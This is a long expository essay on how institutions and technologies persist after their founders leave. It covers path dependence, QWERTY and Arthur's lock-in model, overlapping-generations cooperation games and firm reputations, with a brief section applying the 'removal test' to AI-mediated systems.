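# Self-propagating institutions and incentive structures: how organisations and systems keep behaving the same way after their founders leave

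## What does it mean for an organisation to reproduce its behaviour?

A self-propagating institution is one that goes on producing the same behaviour after the people who designed it have gone. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have tried to explain how this happens, in cases ranging from states to office routines. Suppose a manager sets up a Monday meeting to deal with late deliveries. Five years later, the manager has retired, everyone who attended the first meeting has moved to another job, and the deliveries come on time, but the meeting still takes place. New staff find it in their calendars on their first day, colleagues expect them to come, and someone asks why if they don't.

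An institution is a set of rules, expectations and sanctions that produces regular behaviour in a group. For the Monday meeting, the rule is the time slot, the expectation is that colleagues attend, and the sanction is the awkward question. An organisation, such as the colleagues' firm, is an institution with members and offices. Turnover is the replacement of members by newcomers. A generation is one full round of replacement, so the Monday meeting has outlasted its first generation. The incentive structure is the pattern of rewards and penalties each colleague faces, given what the others do.

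Scholars disagree about what counts as an institution. *The New Institutionalism*, a paper on the reception of the economist Douglass North, finds a confusion of rival notions. North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", a definition that Rixen and Viola (2009) adopt in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*. He treated organisations separately, as the players. A broader usage that counts organisations as institutions is more useful for studying persistence, because a firm or an army can outlast its members much as a rule can. Sociologists agree more with one another. Zucker (1987) found that their main theories share two elements, both present in the Monday meeting: the pattern has a rule-like quality, so that people experience it as a fact outside themselves, and it is embedded in formal structures.

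### Entity, practice and purpose

An institution can survive in at least three senses. It may survive as an entity (the named body that people recognise as the same one), as a practice (what people in it regularly do) or as a purpose (the aim that the practice was supposed to serve).

The German sociologist Georg Simmel was concerned with how a group persists as an entity. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* explains that people still speak of the same state or the same army when none of the original members is alive, and that a group can also dissolve while all its members live on. But a public agency can survive as an entity, keeping its statute, its offices and the public's respect, while its budget shrinks and its staff leave until it does hardly any of its work. Bellanca (2026), in *Institutional Failure Modes*, a working paper in institutional economics, describes such agencies as shells.

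Practices can outlive the system that taught them. After communism fell, governments in Central and Eastern Europe rewrote their administrative law and restructured their ministries. But civil servants trained under the old system kept informal habits that undercut the new rules, according to Bellanca, and each change of government brought a new interpretation of them.

A practice can also continue but come to serve the opposite purpose. *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (Thelen, 1999) gives an example in a footnote. American employers once imposed job classifications to control their workers. Unions could not abolish the system, so they attached their own rules to each class of job, and in time it became a means of union control. By 1999, employers were attacking the classifications and unions were defending them. Political scientists use the term "conversion" when people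 redirect an institution from one set of goals to another.

Labour history has many examples of a purpose outliving the organisation that pursued it. Sweden had unions organised by the material their members worked with, and Germany had organisations based on particular skills. Thelen notes that both kinds withered despite the advantage of an early start. Unions structured differently took over the aim of organising workers.

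### Reproduction and durability

An institution lasts through repeated action, unlike a stone building, which stands from one week to the next without anyone doing anything. A weekly meeting, for example, continues only if people turn up each week. To explain why an institution lasts, we have to explain what makes people repeat those actions.

Software can reproduce some of an organisation's behaviour. SUNY New Paltz's *Deleted Meetings & Events Automatically Reappear* (2016), a help page for users at a state university in New York, describes what happens when someone accepts a meeting invitation, later decides not to go and deletes the calendar entry. Microsoft 365 compares the calendars, treats the missing entry as an error and restores it. To remove it for good, the attendee has to decline the meeting or the organiser has to cancel it. The entry can return without anyone wanting the meeting,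 but people still have to attend.

Bellanca calls an institution self-reproducing only if it generates from within whatever it needs to continue. Many institutions last for outside reasons: a friendly coalition stays in power, nobody has a workable alternative, or disruption would be a greater burden than any one person will bear. These institutions are merely persistent. A Monday meeting that continues because head office orders it every year is persistent. It would be self-reproducing if the team made its decisions there, because people would come to avoid losing a say, and their attendance would let the team keep making decisions there. Real cases fall somewhere between these poles, and Bellanca treats self-reproduction as a matter of degree.

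Rixen and Viola similarly distinguish outside causes from inside ones, and then classify causes by their effect on the institution. Some keep it stable. A third party may enforce the rule, or the rule may be self-enforcing, which means that each participant does best to follow it given that the others do. Other causes make the institution more stable over time, for instance through increasing returns, where each new adopter makes an option more attractive to the next. Still others weaken it, and these can also come from within the institution.

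Scholars disagree about whether any institution can be called self-reproducing. Thelen objects to describing institutions as "freezing", because a party or union with nineteenth-century roots has had to adapt repeatedly to survive, and someone had to do the adapting. A decade later, James Mahoney and Thelen went further, writing that there is "nothing automatic, self-perpetuating, or self-reinforcing about institutional arrangements". *The Development of Political Institutions*, a later book on the same literature, treats that as an overstatement. It argues that people who benefit from an arrangement have an interest in maintaining it, and that the arrangement can be self-reinforcing even if they must spend money and effort to do so. It adds that nothing guarantees they will act or succeed. This seems the better position. An institution that depends on people's effort can still be called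 self-reproducing, provided the institution itself gives them the reasons and the means to make that effort.

### What starts a practice and what keeps it going

The Monday meeting began because of late deliveries, but deliveries are no longer late, so something else must keep it going. In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called this kind of account a "historicist" explanation. An initial cause produces an effect, which then helps cause its own recurrence, so the original cause can disappear without ending the practice. We therefore cannot assume that a practice continues for the reason it began, or that it began for the purpose it serves today.

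The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. Its layout met a mechanical need of early typewriters that later machines did not have, but by then people had learned to type on it. Rixen and Viola, following the economist Paul David, attribute its survival to the effort of relearning. On a larger scale, *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on the philosophy of social science, traces the weakness of American passenger rail to the highway programme of the 1950s, which favoured the car. That choice is now hard to reverse because money has been spent on one option, expertise has grown up around it, and some people's positions depend on it.

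Both are instances of path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, so the same starting conditions could have led to a different outcome. Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that choices made on the basis of "transitory conditions" can persist long after those conditions change. But path dependence is broader than reproduction. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, which repeat one institutional pattern over a long period, from reactive sequences, in which each event provokes the next and the end may look nothing like the beginning. If a strike leads to a crackdown and then to a revolution, the sequence is path-dependent but does not reproduce an institutional pattern.

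The maintaining cause of a practice matters once its designer leaves, as a simple model shows. Suppose a practice has strength *B* this year, its designer puts in effort *D*, and its strength next year is *aB + cD*. Here *a* is the share of the practice that carries itself over, and *c* is how much the designer's effort adds. *D* falls to zero when the designer leaves. If *a* is 1, the practice continues at full strength. If *a* is 0.9, more than half of it is left after six years and about an eighth after twenty. In that second case the practice depends on its designer, but a visitor would still find it reasonably strong for years after the designer left.

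### Four families of explanation

Stinchcombe's scheme does not specify what maintains the behaviour. Mahoney grouped the possible mechanisms into four types, based on utility, function, power or legitimacy, and matched each type with the kind of change that would undo it. In the table, the keyboard example comes from Rixen and Viola, the German and Mexican examples from Thelen, and the welfare state example from Bellanca.

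| Family | Why the arrangement continues | Example | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Participants reckon that keeping it costs them less than switching | Typists who know QWERTY would have to learn a new layout | Stronger competition, or evidence that an alternative pays better |
| Function | A larger system depends on what it does | German vocational training supplies skills on which manufacturers have built their strategies | A shock that changes what the system needs |
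| Power | A group that benefits has the means to defend it | Mexico's ruling party used state patronage to keep organised labour loyal | Weaker elites, or stronger opponents |
| Legitimacy | People believe it is right or proper | Western Europeans came to see social protection as a right of citizenship | A change in beliefs or values |

Function is the hardest of the four to use well. Many useful arrangements disappear, so the usefulness of German training explains its survival only if the benefit feeds back into support for it. Thelen reports research by the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck that shows this feedback. Firms adapted to the training system by making goods that need skilled labour, and then could not do without the system. Thelen therefore prefers to describe this kind of feedback as an effect of incentives.

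Identifying the right family is useful because institutions that look alike can have different weak points. Thelen compares how Mexico and Brazil brought organised labour into national politics, drawing on a study by Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier. The Mexican party, the PRI, gave benefits to ordinary workers, some of whom owed it their jobs. Brazil relied on harassment and repression, and then on excluding labour. Patronage is hard to sustain when the state runs short of money, and economic crisis did weaken the PRI's hold. The party lost the presidency in 2000, the year after Thelen's article appeared.

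Bellanca argues that the families must work together, because an institution reproduces itself only when incentives, shared norms and durable organisations each sustain the other two. In this account, an institution without shared norms runs well until someone challenges its right to exist, as happened to independent central banks after 2008. Without incentives, it gradually loses its resources. Without a durable organisation, its practice drifts as each generation reinterprets the rules.

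The scheme is attractive, but the evidence for it is thin. Bellanca offers the historical cases as illustrations and doesn't claim that they prove causes. One case also doesn't fit the scheme. Bellanca uses the post-communist reforms as the example of missing organisation, but attributes their failure to missing incentives, which according to Bellanca's own table should have led to a loss of resources, not to drift. The three conditions are a useful list of things to look for, but whether an institution needs all of them is an open question.

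### The removal test

A claim that an organisation reproduces its own behaviour needs a test that could prove it wrong. A simple test is to remove the founder, replace the members, disrupt the behaviour, and see whether it returns.

Each stage of staff turnover rules out another explanation for why a practice continues. If a Monday meeting stops when the manager retires, it depended on the manager's effort. If it stops when the last of the original staff leaves, it depended on their habits and loyalties. The organisation reproduces the practice only if newcomers learn it from people who were newcomers themselves. In Lynne Zucker's image, quoted by Thelen, the young learn from their parents' generation and teach their own children, and "the grandparents do not have to be present".

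The push matters because a practice can survive for a long time when nothing disturbs it. Suppose a flood closes the office for a month. If staff drift back to the Monday slot when it reopens, something is restoring the meeting, perhaps a backlog of decisions that nobody could make elsewhere. If they never resume, the meeting had lasted only because nothing had interrupted it. In the arithmetic above, even a practice with *a* equal to 1 would fail this test, since it would stay at whatever level the flood left it. To recover, a practice needs a force that pushes it back up when it falls below its usual level. Bellanca proposes a related test of whether an institution would survive a large change in the outside conditions that now support it.

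The result may differ for entity, practice and purpose. The Monday meeting would pass as an entity and as a practice but fail the test for purpose, since nobody discusses late deliveries any more. The result also depends on when the test is applied, because a dependent practice can fade slowly. Historical cases seldom provide a clean test, because founders do not leave at random moments and institutions that collapsed early left fewer records than those that survived.

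### AI-mediated systems

In an AI-mediated system, AI models make or carry out a substantial share of the decisions. Examples include a lender that lets a model approve most of its loans and a firm whose software agents do the purchasing. The removal test applies to these systems too, but identifying the author is more complicated. A developer trains the model, and an operator, often a different company, deploys it and writes its instructions, so removing one leaves the other in place.

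To be independent of its developer, a model would have to meet all of several conditions. It has to keep running after the developer's servers shut down, so in practice someone else must hold a copy of its parameters. Open weights meet this condition because the parameters are published for anyone to download, run and modify. Someone or something other than the developer has to pay for electricity and replace worn-out hardware. The model's behaviour has to stay the same without the developer's corrections and updates. If the operator replaces the model, the behaviour has to carry over to the new one, as it does from one generation of staff to the next.

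A file of parameters is easy to keep and can sit on a disk for decades, but it produces no behaviour until somebody runs it. A system can therefore work without the person who started it and still depend on whoever runs it. Microsoft's calendar repair tool, which is ordinary software, is an example. It restores a deleted meeting without any help from the person who called it, but if Microsoft switched the service off, the Monday meeting would depend on people again.

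## How can early events lock in an arrangement?

What keeps a practice going doesn't explain why people settled on it rather than another. The Monday meeting, for example, could just as well have been on Tuesday. In the 1980s, economists showed how minor early events can decide such a choice permanently. The simplest illustration is a game of chance called the Pólya urn.

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one white, so the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold three reds and one white, two of each, or one red and three whites. All the possible mixtures remain equally likely after any number of draws.

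The share of red balls moves a lot at first and then hardly at all. The first draw takes it from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more ball changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a value set by chance, and all values from 0 to 100% are equally likely. One game might end with 20% red and the next with 85%. The early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red ends up with the majority three times out of four.

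The result depends on the rule for adding balls. If the player always added a ball of the opposite colour, each colour's share would drift back to one half whatever happened at the start. Pólya's rule usually leaves both colours with a substantial share. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) cites a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and two colleagues about urns with stronger feedback. Suppose a colour's chance of coming up is proportional to the square of its share, so that a colour with 60% of the balls comes up 69% of the time. One colour's share will then approach 100%, but nobody can predict which.

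### Two technologies and two kinds of buyer

Arthur built a model that explains why people would give up an option they like better, which the urn can't explain because balls have no preferences. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued his working paper, turning that paper into the 1989 journal article took six years and 14 rewrites.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents the original version of the model, in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each purchase of one makes it more valuable to the next buyer. An observer knows all of this except the order in which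 the buyers arrive, which looks like a series of coin tosses. Arthur calls the circumstances behind that order "small events".

Take a buyer of type S. Let *vA* and *vB* be what the two technologies are worth to this buyer before anyone has adopted them, with *vB* the larger. Let *s* be the gain from each earlier adopter, and *nA* and *nB* the numbers of earlier adopters. The buyer abandons B when

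*vA* + *s* × *nA* > *vB* + *s* × *nB*

which rearranges to

*nA* − *nB* > (*vB* − *vA*) / *s*

The critical lead is the difference in intrinsic value divided by the value each earlier adopter adds. If B is worth 10 to the buyer, A is worth 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the critical lead is 2 / 0.1 = 20. With 30 owners of A and 10 of B, both technologies are worth 11 and the buyer is indifferent. One more owner of A raises its value to 11.1, and the buyer chooses A despite B's higher intrinsic value. From then on, both types of buyer choose A, so its lead grows with every sale. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical summary, describes this threshold as a point of no return.

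Until one technology reaches the threshold, its lead rises and falls at random. If type R buyers prefer A as strongly as type S buyers prefer B, each technology has an even chance of winning. If buyers who face a tie follow their own preference, lock-in takes 441 purchases on average (the square of 21, the first lead above the threshold). A technology that gets seven buyers ahead has a two-thirds chance of winning, although its lead reflects only who happened to arrive first. Stronger feedback leads to lock-in sooner. If each adopter adds 0.2, the critical lead falls to 10 and lock-in takes 121 purchases on average.

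Subsidising the losing technology late is expensive. When A is 100 buyers ahead, even a type S buyer gets 8 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 5 for choosing B has no effect. The subsidy needed rises with every sale. Arthur points out that a subsidy large enough to work could go too far and drive out the leading technology.

The critical lead also determines how large a disturbance a locked-in arrangement can survive. Suppose A leads by 60 when a fire destroys 30 of its machines. The remaining lead of 30 is above the threshold, so all newcomers still choose A and its lead recovers. If the fire destroys 45 machines, the lead falls to 15, which is below the threshold, so type S buyers go back to choosing B and the outcome is uncertain again.

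Lock-in requires increasing returns that continue for long enough. If a technology's value doesn't depend on how many people use it, each buyer follows personal preference and the market splits about evenly. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, for instance by raising the price of its materials, buyers turn to the less popular one. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can share a market if the gains from further use run out early. The model leaves out sellers who cut prices to win early customers, and buyers who try to guess which technology will win. David suggests that a system may succeed merely because people expect it to.

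### The QWERTY keyboard

David's example is the typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent in 1867 and spent the next six years improving his machine. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the alphabetical keyboard by trial and error. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics completed the QWERTY layout.

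QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival manufacturers had found other ways to prevent jams. One rival keyboard, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

What had changed, according to David, was the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s. Its inventors adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start, and three conditions then favoured QWERTY:

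- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire typists trained on its layout, and a typist's training was worth more if offices had matching machines.
- **Economies of scale.** As more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for offices to use it, which gave the next typist a reason to learn it.
- **Quasi-irreversibility.** Typists couldn't easily replace a skill once they had learned it, while manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply. The machines therefore adapted to the typists.

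Technical interrelatedness can keep a standard in place even after all the original equipment has been replaced. Puffert notes that none of the equipment the first railways built for their track gauge is still in use, but the gauge survives. Railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so any new track or rolling stock has to work with what is already there. An office faces the same constraint when it replaces its typists and typewriters at different times.

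QWERTY lasted without its designer's support. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sholes kept inventing keyboards he considered more efficient, and that in 1889, a year before he died, he applied to patent one whose layout began XPMCH.

### Does lock-in require a mistake?

David wrote that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout patented in 1932. The Navy found that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. The story spread widely, and *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) lists *Fortune*, *The Washington Post* and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* among the places it appeared.

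In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. JLW Newsletter's *History & Technology* reports that August Dvorak, who held the patent, had run the Navy study himself. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked in the laboratory for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). That result is weaker evidence about keyboards, because a laboratory market can't easily reproduce the years of practice that tie a typist to a layout.

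The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch keyboards. David's explanation in his 1985 article is that an employer who pays for retraining loses the benefit when the typist takes another job. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, as the Navy's figure implies, employers would have recovered the cost long before most typists left. Either the figure was wrong or thousands of firms overlooked an easy profit, and the doubts about the study make the first explanation more likely.

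In a later reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) separates path dependence from inefficiency. A historian who claims path dependence has to show that several stable paths were open and that nobody chose among them with today's consequences in mind, but not that the chosen path was worse. David adds that sceptics should bear the burden of proof on whether it was worse, because economic theory gives no reason to expect the best outcome when there is positive feedback. This is only half convincing, because having no reason to assume that QWERTY is the best layout doesn't justify assuming that it is a bad one.

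Neil Kay used probability tests in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) and found strong support for the view that QWERTY was path-dependent. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. These findings are compatible because particular historical circumstances can select an option that also works well.

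Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, divide path dependence into three degrees, which Monotonous Menagerie's reading notes of the same title (2011) define briefly. In the first, the outcome depends on the starting point but involves no inefficiency, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later regret a choice that is costly to change. In the third, people mistakenly end up with a worse outcome than they could have had. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that the first two are common, but argue that the third rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

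David objects that comparing today's options leaves out what people have already spent on living with a poor choice. His example is the millennium bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits, which he estimated cost about $300 billion to fix. Each repair can look cheaper than starting again, but the repairs may together cost more than a better early choice would have.

The second degree, without the third, is enough for an arrangement to outlast its designers, because people will keep an arrangement they regret if changing it would cost more than they would gain. But the critics note that the more people would gain from a switch, the more someone can earn by organising it, for instance by paying for the retraining. Lock-in is therefore most secure when the alternative is only slightly better.

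### From machines to institutions

David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that institutions meet conditions much like those that favoured QWERTY. The first is shared expectations. People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and even a precedent set by luck can create that expectation.

The second condition is an investment that people can't recover. Staff learn an organisation's codes, or its ways of recording and passing on information, and this knowledge loses its value if the codes change. David draws here on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted that people also become less efficient at handling information that doesn't fit the code.

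The third is that rules need to fit together. An organisation that recruits people by family or birthplace will find it hard to promote them on merit, so changing one rule may mean changing several. Arrangements made at the founding can therefore last a long time. The US Federal Reserve still has 12 regional banks, a structure that reflects the influence of banks in the leading financial centres of 1913.

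The political scientist Pierson (2000) applied this argument to politics. He defines path dependence as a social process grounded in increasing returns, and argues that such processes are likely to be common in political life. If so, the order of events matters, and a minor event can have large consequences. According to Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch in *Organizational Path Dependence*, Pierson also thinks that people correct mistakes less well in politics than in markets. Political goals are complex, and it is often hard to tell which action led to which result, so a poor policy may survive where a poor product would fail.

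Sydow and colleagues, who study management, argue that uncertainty about an arrangement doesn't by itself reinforce it. Voters who can't tell whether a tax works may leave it in place, but their uncertainty doesn't make the tax harder to repeal as years pass. A public pension is a better candidate for increasing returns, if each new group of contributors adds people who would lose from its abolition.

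Rixen and Viola object that the concept of path dependence became too loose when it was extended from technology to politics, so it was diagnosed too often. They would keep the term for processes that reinforce themselves from within. By that standard, a constitution that lasts because amendments need a two-thirds majority is stable but not path-dependent, since the threshold doesn't rise as the constitution ages. Pierson himself warned that loose definitions had made the concept less clear, so the disagreement is mainly about how many political cases contain real feedback.

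Increasing returns are also distinct from path dependence, as the social scientist Scott Page has proved. Arthur's model can be adapted to show increasing returns without path dependence. Suppose all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 to them and gains 0.01 with each adopter, while B is worth 8 and gains 0.1. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer, whatever order they arrive in. After 100 purchases A is worth 11, whereas B would have been worth 18 with the same number of users. The market has locked in the worse technology without any influence from chance.

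Early events can lock in an arrangement even without increasing returns. If two teams share a meeting room and one books Monday mornings, the other will choose Tuesdays to avoid a clash. Each slot becomes less attractive once a team has taken it, but the order of booking still decides which team meets on Monday, perhaps for years.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a later appraisal of Arthur's article, Page also distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. The urn illustrates the difference. Every game starts with the same two balls, so the different results come from what happens during the game.

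### Three phases inside an organisation

Lock-in inside a firm needs further explanation because managers, unlike anyone in an ordinary market, can order a change. Sydow and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the preformation phase, the organisation has many options, although its existing routines and culture already favour some of them. The formation phase begins when one decision sets off a self-reinforcing process, and the options narrow as the organisation repeats the same pattern. In the lock-in phase, even newcomers have to adopt the pattern. They keep some freedom in how they carry it out, so Sydow and colleagues compare lock-in to a corridor.

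The decision that starts the process can also be large or deliberate. In the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats, Matsushita, which backed VHS, made an agreement with major Hollywood studios to secure a supply of films. Sydow and colleagues regard this deliberate move as the crucial step towards VHS's victory.

They identify four mechanisms that can drive the formation phase, including coordination, complementarity and learning. Coordination gets easier as more colleagues keep the same working hours, because each of them can plan around the others. Practices are complementary when they are worth more together than apart, as mass production, low-skilled labour and strict hierarchy were in the system known as Fordism. Learning favours existing practices because people get better at what they repeat and would have to start from scratch with anything else.

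The remaining mechanism is adaptive expectations, in which people adopt what they expect others to adopt. Expectations can also create the behaviour that confirms them. Managers who believe their staff are lazy impose strict controls, the staff become passive, and the managers conclude they were right. New managers who see only the passive staff may well conclude the same.

Path dependence differs from imprinting, the lasting mark that founders or founding conditions leave on an organisation. With imprinting, the pattern exists at the start and later members reproduce it, whereas a path-dependent organisation may end up repeating something its founders never planned and could not have predicted. Many newspaper companies, for example, kept to well-practised rules for producing a printed paper and so failed to exploit the internet.

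How an organisation can change a locked-in practice depends on what holds it in place. If people keep to the practice because they need to coordinate, they may switch quickly once they are confident that their colleagues will too. A practice that persists because people have learned to do it well is harder to change, since a new method works less well at first and may need a subsidy until people become good at it. Turnover can also help. If an organisation trains its newcomers incompletely, the old pattern may fade without anyone deciding to end it.

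Unlike David, Sydow and colleagues call an arrangement path dependent only if it is at least potentially inefficient. Almost any fixed practice could become inefficient if conditions changed, so this requirement excludes very little. It is more useful to treat path dependence and inefficiency as separate questions, as David does.

### Who keeps the arrangement running?

Arthur's model explains which technology wins, but it only assumes that new buyers keep arriving and that earlier buyers keep what they bought. The urn model has a similar gap, since its colours keep their shares only while a player keeps drawing balls. QWERTY outlived Sholes because schools kept teaching it and manufacturers kept building it, each for their own reasons.

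Institutions can persist more easily than technologies because they usually have procedures for replacing their members with people who fit existing roles, as David observed in 1994. A technology cannot reproduce itself without human direction. An organisation's codes also tend to work better with use, while machines wear out. But institutions can collapse abruptly, and much of their knowledge may be lost because it exists only in members' heads.

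A typist gains little from a layout that no office uses, but people can gain by breaking an institution's rules. A merchant, for example, can profit by cheating honest partners. David cites research by the economic historian Avner Greif and others on medieval traders, who threatened to exclude cheats from future business. Early events might explain why a group of traders settled on exclusion rather than fines. Whether their successors still carry out the threat depends on what each stands to gain by doing so, a question Greif later took up with the political scientist David Laitin.

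## When do incentives keep an arrangement going without its author?

A medieval merchant who refused to trade with a known cheat might lose a good sale, but refusing was still worthwhile if other merchants would shun anyone who dealt with cheats. The rule was therefore self-enforcing, or what economists call a Nash equilibrium, because nobody could gain by breaking it while the others kept to it. This was true whether or not anyone remembered who had proposed the rule.

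An arrangement of this kind depends on beliefs as well as rewards. If the threat of exclusion works, nobody cheats and nobody sees it carried out, so the merchants rely on the expectation that it would be. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that such expectations last only if experience keeps confirming them. They also explain that people stick to a rule when conditions change a little because they rarely know all the relevant facts, have limited attention, and risk being out of step with the rest if they switch alone.

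### How much must members care about the future?

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. Suppose two merchants trade once a year, and each can deal honestly or cheat. Each earns 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the honest merchant earns 0. In a single year, a merchant earns more by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 1.

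Repetition can change this. Suppose each merchant deals honestly until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 next year. A merchant who stays honest earns 3 every year, which is worth 3 / (1 − δ) today. A merchant who cheats earns 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

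Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. A merchant who cheats gains an extra 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, and with a discount factor of 1/2 the gain equals the total discounted loss.

The punishment is credible because once both merchants are cheating, neither gains by being honest alone. For the same reason, two merchants who cheat from the start will go on cheating however patient they are. Incentives can therefore sustain either honesty or cheating, and something else, such as the early events in Arthur's model, must determine which one a group settles into.

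Turnover makes cooperation harder because people care less about a future they may not be there for. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, multiplies a member's ordinary discount factor by the chance of still being a member next year. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 90% chance of staying, the result is 0.855, well above the threshold for cooperation. If members are just as patient but half of them leave each year, the result falls to 0.475 and cooperation fails.

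### Members who are about to leave

A known leaving date is worse for cooperation than a random one. A merchant in the last year before retirement has nothing to lose by cheating. If both merchants retire in the same year, both will cheat in that year, so honesty the year before earns no reward. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both cheat from the start.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with short careers can cooperate more if the organisation itself has no end date and their careers overlap. The merchants' payoffs can illustrate this. Suppose a two-person firm always has one junior and one senior partner, and each partner spends a year in each role. The senior, who is about to leave, always shirks. The custom is that the junior works hard anyway, earning 0 this year and 5 as a senior next year. If a junior ever shirks, the custom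 ends and everyone shirks from then on, so that junior earns 1 in each year. Working hard pays if

5δ ≥ 1 + δ

which requires a discount factor of only 1/4. The partners earn 5 between them each year, which is less than the 6 they would earn if both worked hard but more than the 2 they would earn if both shirked. Cremer likewise found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks.

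Longer careers allow more cooperation because the final years, when members act selfishly, make up a smaller part of them. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved that members can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough.

These results depend on newcomers respecting a history they had no part in. A junior in the example could shirk and tell the next junior that the custom starts now. If the next junior agreed, the first would earn 1 this year and 5 the next, more than by following the custom. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that rational members would expect this. Any later generation in the founders' position must do at least as well as the founders did, or it will restart the custom. The two-person firm fails this test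 because its first senior benefited from a junior's hard work without having worked hard as a junior.

Newcomers also have to find out what happened before they arrived. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, study members who saw nothing that happened before they joined. A new junior who can't tell whether the senior worked hard last year can't punish the senior for shirking.

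The laboratory evidence is discouraging. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) found that players left to themselves failed to use the link between generations. When the experimenters recommended a strategy of permanent punishment, a substantial share of players responded. The published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), gives the players' failure to use the link on their own as its main finding.

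*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tested whether overlap increases cooperation by comparing two-person groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping groups paid attention to the group's history, but cooperation rose little, and the experimenters found "at best weak support" for the theory. The models show that selfish people with short careers could sustain cooperation, but they don't show that people will learn to cooperate without being taught.

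### A reputation that the owner can sell

An owner who is about to retire has a reason to behave well if the firm's good name is for sale. The economist David Kreps developed this idea in a 1984 talk in Japan, which appeared in English as Kreps (1990), *Corporate culture and economic theory*. He started from the problem that an employment contract can't cover every situation. Employees have to trust the employer to decide fairly when something unexpected happens, but any one employer may not be around for long. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that Kreps's answer was to treat the firm as an intangible name that passes from one short-lived employer to the next.

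A set of online study notes, *Kreps (1990)* (2010), describes the simplest case. An owner buys a firm's name, uses it for a period and resells it at the same price, but the name becomes worthless if the owner abuses people's trust. Suppose treating the staff fairly earns an owner 10 this year, while exploiting them earns 15. An owner who will retire at the end of the year still treats them fairly if the name will sell for more than 5. The buyer pays because staff trust the name and because it can be sold again. This works only if there is always another buyer. If everyone knew who the last owner would be, that owner would have no one to sell the name to and would exploit the staff, so nobody would trust the name or buy it from the previous owner.

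Staff also have to agree on what counts as unfair, which is difficult when nobody foresaw the situation. In Kreps's theory, corporate culture gives them the principles to judge by. A firm might be known for never cutting pay in a downturn. Such a simple principle may not suit every case, but everyone can see when an owner breaks it.

Economists disagree about whether a firm's reputation can survive a sale that customers know about. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, owners at the end of their careers work as hard as young ones if customers can't observe the sale of the firm, but the market for firm names can collapse if they can. In Hakenes's model, customers see the change of owner and stay because they correctly expect good owners to buy good firms.

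A firm's name can also outlast the conduct that made it valuable. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name*, shows that when customers cannot see that a name has been sold, there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy names with good reputations. The firm then survives, but its practices depend on who bought it.

### How newcomers inherit distrust

Bad conduct can also persist through reputation. In Tirole's model, newcomers can become corrupt because of what their predecessors did, even if nobody teaches them to be.

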